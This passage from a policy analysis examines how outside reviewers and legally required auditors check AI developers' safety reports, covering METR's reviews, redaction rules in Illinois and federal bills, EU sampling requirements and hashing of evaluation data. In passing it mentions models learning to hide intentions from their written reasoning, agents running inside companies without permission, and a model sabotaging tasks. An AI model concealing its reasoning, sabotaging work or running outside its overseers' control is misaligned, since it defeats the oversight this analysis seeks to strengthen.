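A checklist records what a company believes, though, and the company may be wrong. One of METR's statements concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might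 not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR would have relied on the first answer if it hadn't asked a follow-up question, though nothing suggests that the answer was dishonest. Anthropic had also used the reliability of the model's reasoning as evidence that the model was safe. A checklist therefore works best as a list of things to investigate.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview can expose a blatant falsehood, but it does little to verify facts that only a few specialists know.

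The public saw even less. METR could publish its questions to Anthropic but not the answers, or which statements the company had confirmed. Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 evaluation, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the public report omitted some details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

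Developers could publish the answers themselves. A statement such as "We did not penalise the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought" reveals very little about how a company trains its models. If the statement were false, publishing it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer makes no such public commitment when only METR can read its confirmation.

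Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed METR unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving. METR used this material to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

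### Who controls publication

METR works under nondisclosure agreements, so the companies have had some control over most of what it publishes about them. The amount of control has varied:

| Review or evaluation | The company's control over publication | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text | METR redacted three kinds of detail |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text, on the informal understanding that it was checking for leaks | Nothing |
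| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic could require redactions or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
| Research automation section, May 2026 | Anthropic could require redactions or veto the whole review | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | No company could block the report, but each controlled its own unpublished information and could leave without announcement | Companies removed or anonymised some details, mostly without a mark |

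Checking for leaks is a reasonable condition, because a reviewer who has read a company's training secrets might reveal one by accident, and the company is best placed to notice. The METR sentence reworded in March, for example, had revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR told readers about the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

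A veto over the whole review is much harder to defend, because it lets a company suppress a conclusion that contains no secrets. METR said the veto existed because it and Anthropic were still testing the process, and that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic's current policy places no restrictions on reviewers beyond confidentiality, which seems to rule out a veto in any full external review.

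A company's veto over reviews can distort the public record even when every published review correctly states that the company didn't veto it. Suppose a reviewer examines ten reports and finds serious fault with three. If the company blocks two of the three critical reviews, the public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical, and concludes that problems are less than half as common as they are.

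Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing a report. In the example, readers would then know that ten reviews had begun and only eight had appeared. They couldn't be sure why two were missing, but the company would be expected to explain.

For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR kept control of the final text and sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report joined and then left. METR said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

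Its treatment of redactions was also less informative than in the earlier reviews. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It covered the rest with one general statement at the top that nothing else the companies had removed was important. METR acknowledged that these unlisted redactions included some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims. A reader who disagreed with METR about what was important could not tell where the unlisted redactions were.

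Reviews can also become milder before publication because the developer has fixed the problems. METR's review of the pilot report initially listed six significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. Early access can therefore improve a report, but it also hides how many problems the company missed on its own. METR (2026) published both versions of the Opus 4.6 review and recommended the earlier one, which covered the report as METR first received it.

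### How much a reviewer's approval is worth

Readers can most trust the facts that a reviewer could check directly. METR had both versions of the pilot report, so it could see whether Anthropic had marked every cut. Leaving a cut unmarked would also have been risky because, as Anthropic explained in the report, technical staff across the company could read the redacted text too.

METR's view that a redaction was reasonable is less certain, because it depends on how METR weighed secrecy against transparency. It accepted redactions where disclosure would plausibly help competitors and would do little for the public. Someone deciding whether to regulate Anthropic might want a stronger reason to withhold information, particularly the compute estimate that METR itself considered material. A second reviewer with different priorities would help show which judgements are widely shared.

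A reviewer can disagree with a redaction without revealing what it conceals. In the case of Model K, a reviewer who had read the original could write:

> The developer has marked all three redactions in the public version. Two remove commercial details that do not affect our assessment. The third removes the result of a safeguard test, and we think the developer could publish most of it safely. We consider that result material, and because of it we do not agree that Model K adds little to the risk of a biological attack.

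This criticism contains no failure rate and doesn't hint at how to defeat the safeguard, so a company that could only check for leaks would have no honest reason to change it. A company with a veto could still keep it from the public. No METR review of an Anthropic report has yet been this critical. METR has agreed with the overall risk verdict each time and has never called a redaction unjustified. Anthropic did publish, or let METR publish, some serious criticism of its evidence, which is a good sign. But that doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who rejected its conclusion and said that a redaction hid the reason.

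Reviewers may also soften their criticism to keep their access. METR was unusually frank about this, writing that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the silent exit option and its "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. Many careful authors would do the same, but unlike most of them, METR needs the company's permission to write its next report.

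Anthropic's selection rules say that reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. These rules exclude obvious conflicts, but they allow reviewers that depend heavily, though not entirely, on access, as almost any organisation with enough experience of frontier models will. Legally required auditors don't rely on the developer's goodwill in quite the same way, though the developer may still choose and pay them.

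*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. External review only partly changes this. METR mostly examined Anthropic's argument and asked to see more of the company's evidence. When that evidence fell short, METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without serious trouble.

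A reviewer won't have the second kind of evidence for a model that the public never uses. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company has no plans to release. According to The Next Web, it hasn't been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release. If METR reviewed the company's case for Model 2 and found it as weak as the staff survey, METR would have far less outside evidence to rely on. It could run its own tests if Anthropic gave it access, but for almost everything else it would depend on what the company chose to write down and share.

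## What do auditors required by law see, and what may be cut from their reports?

Reviewers whom a developer invites depend on its goodwill for documents, and sometimes for permission to publish. Illinois relies on a legal duty instead. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going a significant step further than the California and New York laws because it requires an independent audit every year. Later that month, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with two kinds of outside examination. The Illinois law and the federal bill both entitle the auditor to unredacted documents, but they differ on what the auditor must judge and on whether any official reads the whole report.

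### What Illinois will audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. They apply to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same group that California's stricter rules cover.

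Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with all of section 10. That section covers the developer's safety framework and transparency reports, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows redactions on the same five grounds as California's SB 53. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the developer's redactions were necessary and properly explained, a task that SB 53 does not assign to anyone.

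An auditor could still be lenient. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain only "material deviations". If a developer redacted five harmless figures without good reason, the auditor might consider that too minor to mention.

The audit also doesn't test whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, because the developer sets its own risk thresholds. If Model K's developer promised in its framework to test the pathogen filter, and did so, it kept its promise however badly the filter performed. But the auditor can still raise the problem under section 10's ban on misleading statements. The developer may have violated that ban if it publicly concluded that Model K adds little risk while knowing that one trick defeats the filter nine times in ten.

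### What the auditor may demand

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the act. The requirement to provide unredacted documents is easy to apply, since the auditor can compare the public framework with the original. But the auditor and developer could disagree about which other materials are reasonably necessary, and the act doesn't specify who decides. For example, an auditor would probably ask for the transcripts behind Model K's filter test, and the developer might reply that a table of results was enough.

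It also grants access only to "materials", with no express right to interview staff or use the model. That could matter a great deal, because METR learned about a flawed experiment in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 by asking questions and would not have found it by comparing the redacted and unredacted reports.

A developer can't withhold a document from the auditor on the grounds that it contains a trade secret, but it can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read on the premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes or copies. These rules must serve to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but the act doesn't limit how strict they may be. An auditor might have to read thousands of pages in a supervised room and then write a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls from memory.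 The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so the auditor can object to the restrictions there.

Classified results are a separate problem. A state law can't authorise a developer to show them to an auditor who lacks federal clearance.

The text the Illinois General Assembly passed sets a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to have the required audit done, and up to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue. Withholding a document from the auditor isn't on the list of violations, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the promised access isn't the audit the act requires. That seems a strong argument, but somebody would first have to tell the attorney general about the refusal. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is also at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

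### Who reads the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact from this report on its own conduct, and the auditor has no say in the redactions.

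The act doesn't define "appropriate", a word that New York dropped from its own law in March. But the act's redaction clause covers any document that a developer publishes to comply with section 10, including the audit report. The developer should therefore need one of the five grounds for each cut, and should have to describe and justify the cut.

Officials can also ask for access to the report, but this right seems to add almost nothing, because the copy they get is again "subject to the redactions permitted under subsection (g)", the redaction clause. If the public copy contains only those redactions, officials will read what anyone can read on the developer's website. The right would help them only if "appropriate" allowed deeper cuts in the public copy. On either reading, a developer can redact trade secrets from the attorney general's copy of the audit report, which New York's 2025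 text would not have allowed for safety protocols.

The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain more than this sometimes, because it exempted from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that they possess, along with the auditor's working papers. A developer might hand these over voluntarily or under a court order in a lawsuit, but the act gives officials no routine way to get them. An auditor who found something alarming couldn't safely send it to the state, because the developer may impose confidentiality requirements. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably means the developer's own staff.

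### The FRONTIER Act's annual audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar annual audit of any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with little to sell yet, which Illinois's law would not. The audits would begin a year after the bill became law.

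Much of the wording matches SB 315, including the list of security rules a developer may impose. But the federal auditor would have broader rights, with "timely" access to records, staff and computer systems as well as documents. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The audit itself would cover only whether the developer followed its framework, so the auditor wouldn't have to check the transparency reports, the redactions or whether the developer had misled anyone. The auditor of Model K could read the full test result, see that the developer had redacted it in the public version, and have no duty to mention this.

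Section 4(f) governs redactions to the framework, the transparency report and the published audit report. It is looser than the Illinois and California clauses in some ways and stricter in others. It lets a developer redact "to" protect a listed interest, without saying that the redaction must be "necessary". A court might read a similar limit into the clause, but the developer would have more room to argue. The bill also adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a ground, without defining them. Model K's developer could say that the pathogen filter is such a mechanism and that its failure rate shows where it is weak. Under SB 53, it would have to show that removing the rate was necessary for public safety or cybersecurity.

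The federal bill would require the developer to describe and justify every redaction. California and Illinois require this only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, an exception the federal bill lacks.

Section 4(f) would also require the developer to send an unredacted copy of each redacted publication to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. This is a large improvement on the state laws, but it conflicts with the bill's rules on audits. Section 4(c) has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, and provides access on request to a report with the same kinds of redactions. But a published audit report with redactions is a redacted publication, so section 4(f) would require the developer to send the full text as well.

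Section 4(f) is probably best read as giving the Under Secretary the full report, since it contains no exception for audits. A developer would reply that the specific rule for audit reports overrides the general one, and that a right to request a redacted copy would be pointless if the official already had the full report. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence on which rule applies.

The bill also gives these copies less protection than the material covered by section 5. It exempts that material from the Freedom of Information Act, but leaves the unredacted publications under section 4 to that act's general exemptions. Developers could reasonably ask for a stronger guarantee before sending their most sensitive pages to the federal government.

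### Licensed verification organisations

The bill has stricter rules for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer kept its promises and whether its precautions are adequate, meaning that they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test also applies to models that only the developer's staff use.

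An IVO could ask for access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If these rules materially limited the IVO's work, its report would have to describe how. A senior IVO official would also certify that the report "does not omit any material information".

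At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Commerce would have the full text before the developer could redact anything. The bill doesn't forbid the developer and the IVO from quietly negotiating over a draft, but an IVO that softened a material finding would put its licence and a signed certification at risk. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also ask for the evidence behind the report.

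State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, but the bill is unclear about which version they would get. One provision entitles them to the redacted copy, while another lets them opt in to reports submitted under the subsection through which Commerce receives the full text.

The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Section 5(m) has tighter redaction rules than section 4(f), permitting redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The trade secrets needn't be the developer's own, so the clause could also protect an IVO's test questions.

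Under Section 5(m), the public version may also leave out material that the IVO placed in a confidential annex, but it must describe and justify this "omitted material" as it would a redaction. Readers would know that the annex exists and roughly what it contains. The rule does not cover evidence that never reached the IVO.

### Standards for justifying a cut

A duty to justify redactions achieves little if "trade secret" counts as a justification. Section 3(e) of the bill would let the Under Secretary set standards for the justifications required by both redaction clauses. Commerce could, for example, require a developer to explain the harm from publication, why a smaller cut wouldn't work, and whether the missing text is material. Model K's developer might then have to write:

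> [Redacted: the success rate of one method of getting past the pathogen filter. Publication would encourage attempts to find the method. A range would carry the same risk. The figure weakens our conclusion about biological attacks.]

A critic could now dispute the claim about the range, which would be impossible with a two-word label.

Under section 3(e), the Under Secretary "may" set such standards but doesn't have to, whereas the bill requires regulations on frameworks and IVO licences within 180 days of enactment. The section 3(e) power covers only procedures and justifications, so Commerce couldn't remove "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the list of grounds and probably couldn't add a necessity test to section 4(f). But requiring developers to explain publicly why they needed each cut might have a similar effect.

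### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and its Democratic co-author, Rep. Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte. The new version would reportedly add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

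The rewrite of the bill could decide whether the Illinois audits go ahead. The original would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That phrase alone doesn't settle whether the bill would block the Illinois audit duty, which the state enacted before the bill was introduced but which starts only in 2028. According to a summary that Trahan released on November 19, the rewrite would instead let more protective state laws survive. Its full text had not appeared by November 29, when the outlet published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

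Illinois has also left itself the option of letting developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, if that law requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. Illinois officials could reasonably say that the FRONTIER Act's annual audit isn't equivalent, because it doesn't cover misleading statements or redactions.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verification |
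|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Question for the auditor | Did the developer comply with section 10, including its redaction clause? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the developer's precautions adequate? |
| Access to unredacted material | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
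| Limit on the developer's security rules | None, beyond the interests they must protect | None, beyond the interests they must protect | Reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Who cuts the public report | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the full report | The developer | The developer, and probably the Under Secretary | The developer and the Under Secretary, with the US attorney general on request |

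### Does full access for the auditor make up for the public's summary?

All three schemes require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the public gets more than a summary. Critics of redaction can still object that only the auditor reads everything, so people exposed to the risk can't check the conclusion for themselves.

Financial auditing suggests that the public may not need to see all the evidence behind a safety document if an auditor has checked it. Investors rely on a company's accounts without reading its invoices because an auditor has examined a selection of them. But a listed company publishes complete accounts and can't black out parts of its auditor's opinion, while an AI developer could redact both its safety document and the auditor's criticism of it.

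Suppose that the Illinois auditor of Model K writes:

> The developer followed its framework but published a misleading statement. It concluded that Model K adds little to the risk of a biological attack, and redacted a test in which one technique got past the pathogen filter in 9 of 10 attempts. It should publish that success rate.

The developer might publish:

> The developer followed its framework but published a misleading statement. [Two sentences redacted: details of a safeguard weakness, public safety.]

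This is better than no audit, because readers know that an independent body found a violation, and the attorney general has a reason to investigate. But readers can't tell which statement was misleading, and someone deciding whether to use Model K needs to know that.

Auditors, like invited reviewers, can prevent most of this by keeping their criticism separate from the dangerous detail. The Illinois clause gives no ground for cutting "The developer's conclusion about biological attacks is misleading, because a redacted test result contradicts it". An Illinois developer would have to publish that sentence or risk a penalty, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed one like it in METR's 2026 reviews. This is the main advantage of a compulsory audit over an invited review.

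It is uncertain whether an auditor would write so bluntly. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. A federal licence would give an IVO a stronger reason to be strict, since the Under Secretary could revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but the developer would still choose among the licensed organisations.

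Full access also helps only if the auditor knows what to ask for. Neither the redacted nor the unredacted version of Anthropic's February 2026 report mentioned the contractor platforms that ran without biological filters, so an auditor who compared the two would not have learned about them. An auditor who asked for a list of every system on which the models ran without filters might have found the gap quickly.

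## When can samples or substitute data replace a raw dataset?

An auditor who wants to check a claim in a safety document usually asks for data, such as the transcripts of a test or the text used to train a model. Developers rarely hand over a whole dataset, often for good reasons. They may instead offer a few examples, a random sample, totals, artificial records, or a supervised look at the original. Whether a substitute is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can learn from one example what kind of question a biology test contains, but not how often a model passes.

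### Why developers withhold raw data

Chat logs contain personal data, and deleting names doesn't always prevent identification, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. Training data contains copyrighted books and articles, and a licence to train on them doesn't normally allow the developer to republish them. The choice of sources may be a trade secret, as xAI argued in its case against California's AB 2013. Test questions lose their value if later models train on them. A transcript in which a model gave useful advice about a pathogen would give an attacker the same help as the original answer.

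Some of these problems disappear if the developer shows the data to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, instead of publishing it. She can read test questions without spoiling the test. Copyright mainly restricts copying, so letting her read a book on the developer's own computer should raise few difficulties. Personal data is harder to share, because a stranger who reads someone's medical questions invades that person's privacy even if she never repeats them.

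### One question in place of a whole test

Biological tests are the clearest case for publishing an example rather than the whole test, because the full set of questions could be dangerous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. One of its 28 criteria is that reports include an example from each test.

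A developer earns partial credit by publishing one question with a sample answer. It may redact most of both, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, it must also state whether the example is representative of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat, and explain any way it isn't.

The standard includes an invented example of a test question and answer. The question calls for a protocol to enhance a pathogen by genetic modification and lists four things that the answer must cover. The pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps are all blacked out, but each long cut in the answer is labeled with its approximate length. A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The example shows readers that the test demands detailed planning and not just recall, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

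*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and found no example question in any of them. For instance, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to retrieve facts or reason through a plan.

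Reed and colleagues accept that publishing test questions can contaminate later models' training data, but argue that publishing only one example preserves many of the benefits of keeping a test private. The arithmetic supports this, since one question out of 33 is 3% of the test. The developer can also exclude that question from future scores.

To get full credit under the standard, a developer that runs only part of a test must state how many questions the original has and explain how it chose the subset. If a developer can't safely publish a detail, it can show the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

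An example can't show that the test was good or that the developer scored it correctly. Readers also can't verify that the example is typical, because they have nothing to compare it with.

### The EU's five random samples

Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, developers must give European officials a Model Report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample might be a question with the model's answer, or the record of a longer, step-by-step task. The developer must also include any record of such a task that materially affects how someone would understand a risk, even if the random draw missed it. The AI Office can later ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

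The stated purpose is to help officials interpret the results for themselves. Five samples are enough for an official to see whether the questions make sense and the grading looks fair, but they are far too few to establish how often something goes wrong.

Suppose a proportion *p* of the records contain a fault, such as a harmful answer that the developer graded as a refusal. The chance that *n* random draws all miss the faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest fault rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

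*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If five randomly drawn records all look fine, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty records is about 45%, because at that rate five draws would all look fine one time in twenty. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size *n*, so 300 clean samples lower it to about 1%.

| Random samples, all without a fault | Highest fault rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of drawing at least one fault if the true rate is 1% |
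|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost certain |

The Code requires five samples from each evaluation, so a developer that ran 20 evaluations would supply 100. If all 100 were clean, the average fault rate across the 20 evaluations could still be about 3%, and the rate in any one of them could be 45%.

These figures assume that the evaluator recognises a fault when she sees one and that the draws are independent. If a developer asked its model 30 questions ten times each, she would learn much less from the 300 transcripts than from transcripts of 300 different questions.

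Nine of the 200 harmful requests sent to Model K got through the pathogen filter. Five transcripts drawn at random would miss all nine about 79% of the time, and an evaluator would need to draw 56 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A targeted sample can be smaller. If the evaluator knew that the testers had split ten of the requests across two conversations, she could draw five transcripts from those ten, and at least four would be failures because the filter blocked only one of the ten. To draw such a sample, she needs an index of the kinds of request in the test. The index would reveal very little, and the AI Office could reasonably request it along with the samples.

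### Samples that the developer picks

None of this arithmetic works if the developer chooses the samples. If 9,700 of a dataset's 10,000 transcripts are faulty, the developer can still hand over 300 clean ones. It could do the same if only ten were faulty, so the evaluator can't tell from those 300 which dataset they came from.

Hand-picked examples can still be good evidence that a behavior exists. One transcript of a model sabotaging a task proves that the model can do this, and a developer has little reason to invent such a transcript. That is why the Code calls for revealing records as well as randomly chosen ones.

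The Code calls for random samples but lets the developer draw them. A dishonest developer could keep redrawing until it got five samples it liked. Even if half the records were faulty, a clean set of five would turn up about once in every 32 draws, and a computer can make that many draws in a fraction of a second. The AI Office can't detect this from the samples themselves.

Officials could choose the record numbers instead, but then the developer might alter an embarrassing record before handing it over. The evaluator needs a way to lock the contents of the dataset before anyone chooses records from it.

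### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function can do this by turning a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a fingerprint of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to work backwards from the fingerprint to a file that they can't guess.

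A developer and an evaluator could use fingerprints like this:

1. The developer numbers every record and attaches a random string to each, so that outsiders can't guess a short record and check the guess.
2. It takes a fingerprint of each record, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one is left. It publishes that one with the number of records.
3. The evaluator chooses record numbers at random, ideally from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery drawn after publication.
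4. The developer hands over those records, with the few intermediate fingerprints that connect each to the published one. For a million records, that is about 20 per record.
5. The evaluator repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the published fingerprint.

If it does, she knows that those records were in the dataset, in exactly that form, when the developer published the fingerprint. The developer couldn't have replaced them after learning which ones she wanted, and the public learns nothing about the other records.

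The rules should also cover refusals. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a record, such as one containing a user's medical history. But if the evaluator replaces each refused record with another, the developer can find a reason to refuse every bad one. The evaluator should therefore count each refusal as a possible fault. If the developer refused six of 300 records and the other 294 were clean, the highest fault rate compatible with the sample would rise from 1% to about 4%.

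A fingerprint can't show that the original dataset was complete or honestly compiled. The developer could delete the worst transcripts before calculating the fingerprint, or run the test on a different model from the one named in the report. It could also pad the data with easy requests. If Model K's developer added 1,800 requests that the filter always blocks, the failure rate would fall from 4.5% to 0.45%, and a random sample of 56 would miss all nine failures about 77% of the time.

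A fingerprint of a dataset also can't reveal records that were left out by mistake. When Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents missed a batch of transcripts, a fingerprint of the ones it did search would still have matched. Fingerprinting and numbering each test run as it finishes would work better, because a missing run would leave a gap in the numbers.

Neither the EU Code nor the state laws expressly require any of this. The Code's transparency chapter, as AGORA reproduces it, commits signatories to protecting their model documentation from "unintended alterations", which sounds more like a rule about accidents than about fraud. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical tools for AI governance, found that trust in evaluation reports still depends on developers reporting honestly and completely. It treats cryptographic proof of an evaluation as an academic proposal that commercial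 services have yet to adopt.

Pressure for stronger verification is growing in Europe. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objected that the most demanding duties for AI developers rest on self-declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results. Fingerprints would be a good place to start, since calculating them costs very little and reveals no trade secrets.

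### Totals and averages

Most readers see only a score, not the individual records. This protects people's privacy and keeps test questions secret, but it can also leave out important information.

For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a virology troubleshooting test by the nonprofit SecureBio, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that the models may have reached the highest score the easier version could measure. The published score was accurate, but someone relying on it would have missed a real increase in a dangerous skill.

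*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that readers can't diagnose many such flaws from overall scores. It recommends that developers also publish the model's response to each question, wherever this is legal and ethical. Publishing responses about biological weapons often won't be, but a developer could still publish one row per question, giving the topic, the difficulty and whether the model got it right, without the text.

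Even a simple breakdown can help, such as separate failure rates for Model K's 190 ordinary requests and its ten unusual ones.

But breakdowns can expose people. If a table of chat data shows that one user in a small town asked about poisons, the neighbours may work out who it was. Statistical agencies therefore often suppress figures for very small groups. Doing the same with safety data could hide important results, because the small groups are often the ones that matter, as Model K's ten split requests were. A sensible rule would suppress figures for small groups of people but not for small groups of test questions.

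### What the EU template lists and leaves out

The EU requires all providers of general-purpose models, including those that release their models openly, to publish a summary of their training data, and it sets what the summary must contain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that its template for the summary is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice, so companies such as Meta can't avoid it by declining to sign the Code.

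The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) varies the detail by source to protect trade secrets:

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave general or out |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link | The contents of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and the type, such as text or video | The sellers, titles and amounts |
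| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known | The contents of the rest |
| Web pages it collected itself | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual pages |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, the type, and which services it came from | Everything else |
| AI-generated data | The name of any model on the market that produced it | Details of unreleased models, beyond a general description |

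A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for one type of content. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Nobody has to disclose the exact mix of sources. Providers report the total size by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two datasets in the middle box can differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

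The European Commission designed the template mainly for people with rights to enforce, such as authors. For example, developers have to disclose little about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about it. That makes sense for copyright, but a biologist who isn't party to those contracts may not be able to tell whether a model was trained on a licensed archive of virology papers.

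The domain list has a similar weakness. The top 10% of sites may well supply most of the text, but they would probably not include a small site with detailed weapons instructions. If a rightsholder asks whether a provider used an unlisted site, the European Commission recommends that the provider answer, but the provider doesn't have to. The recommendation is also aimed at people with a legal interest in the content.

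The template includes a description of how the provider removed illegal material, such as terrorist content. Most hazardous biology papers are legal, and the template's definition of these measures excludes choosing data to affect a model's capabilities, so Model K's developer could complete every field without mentioning its biology filter. Under AB 2013, by comparison, developers must disclose whether and why they cleaned their data.

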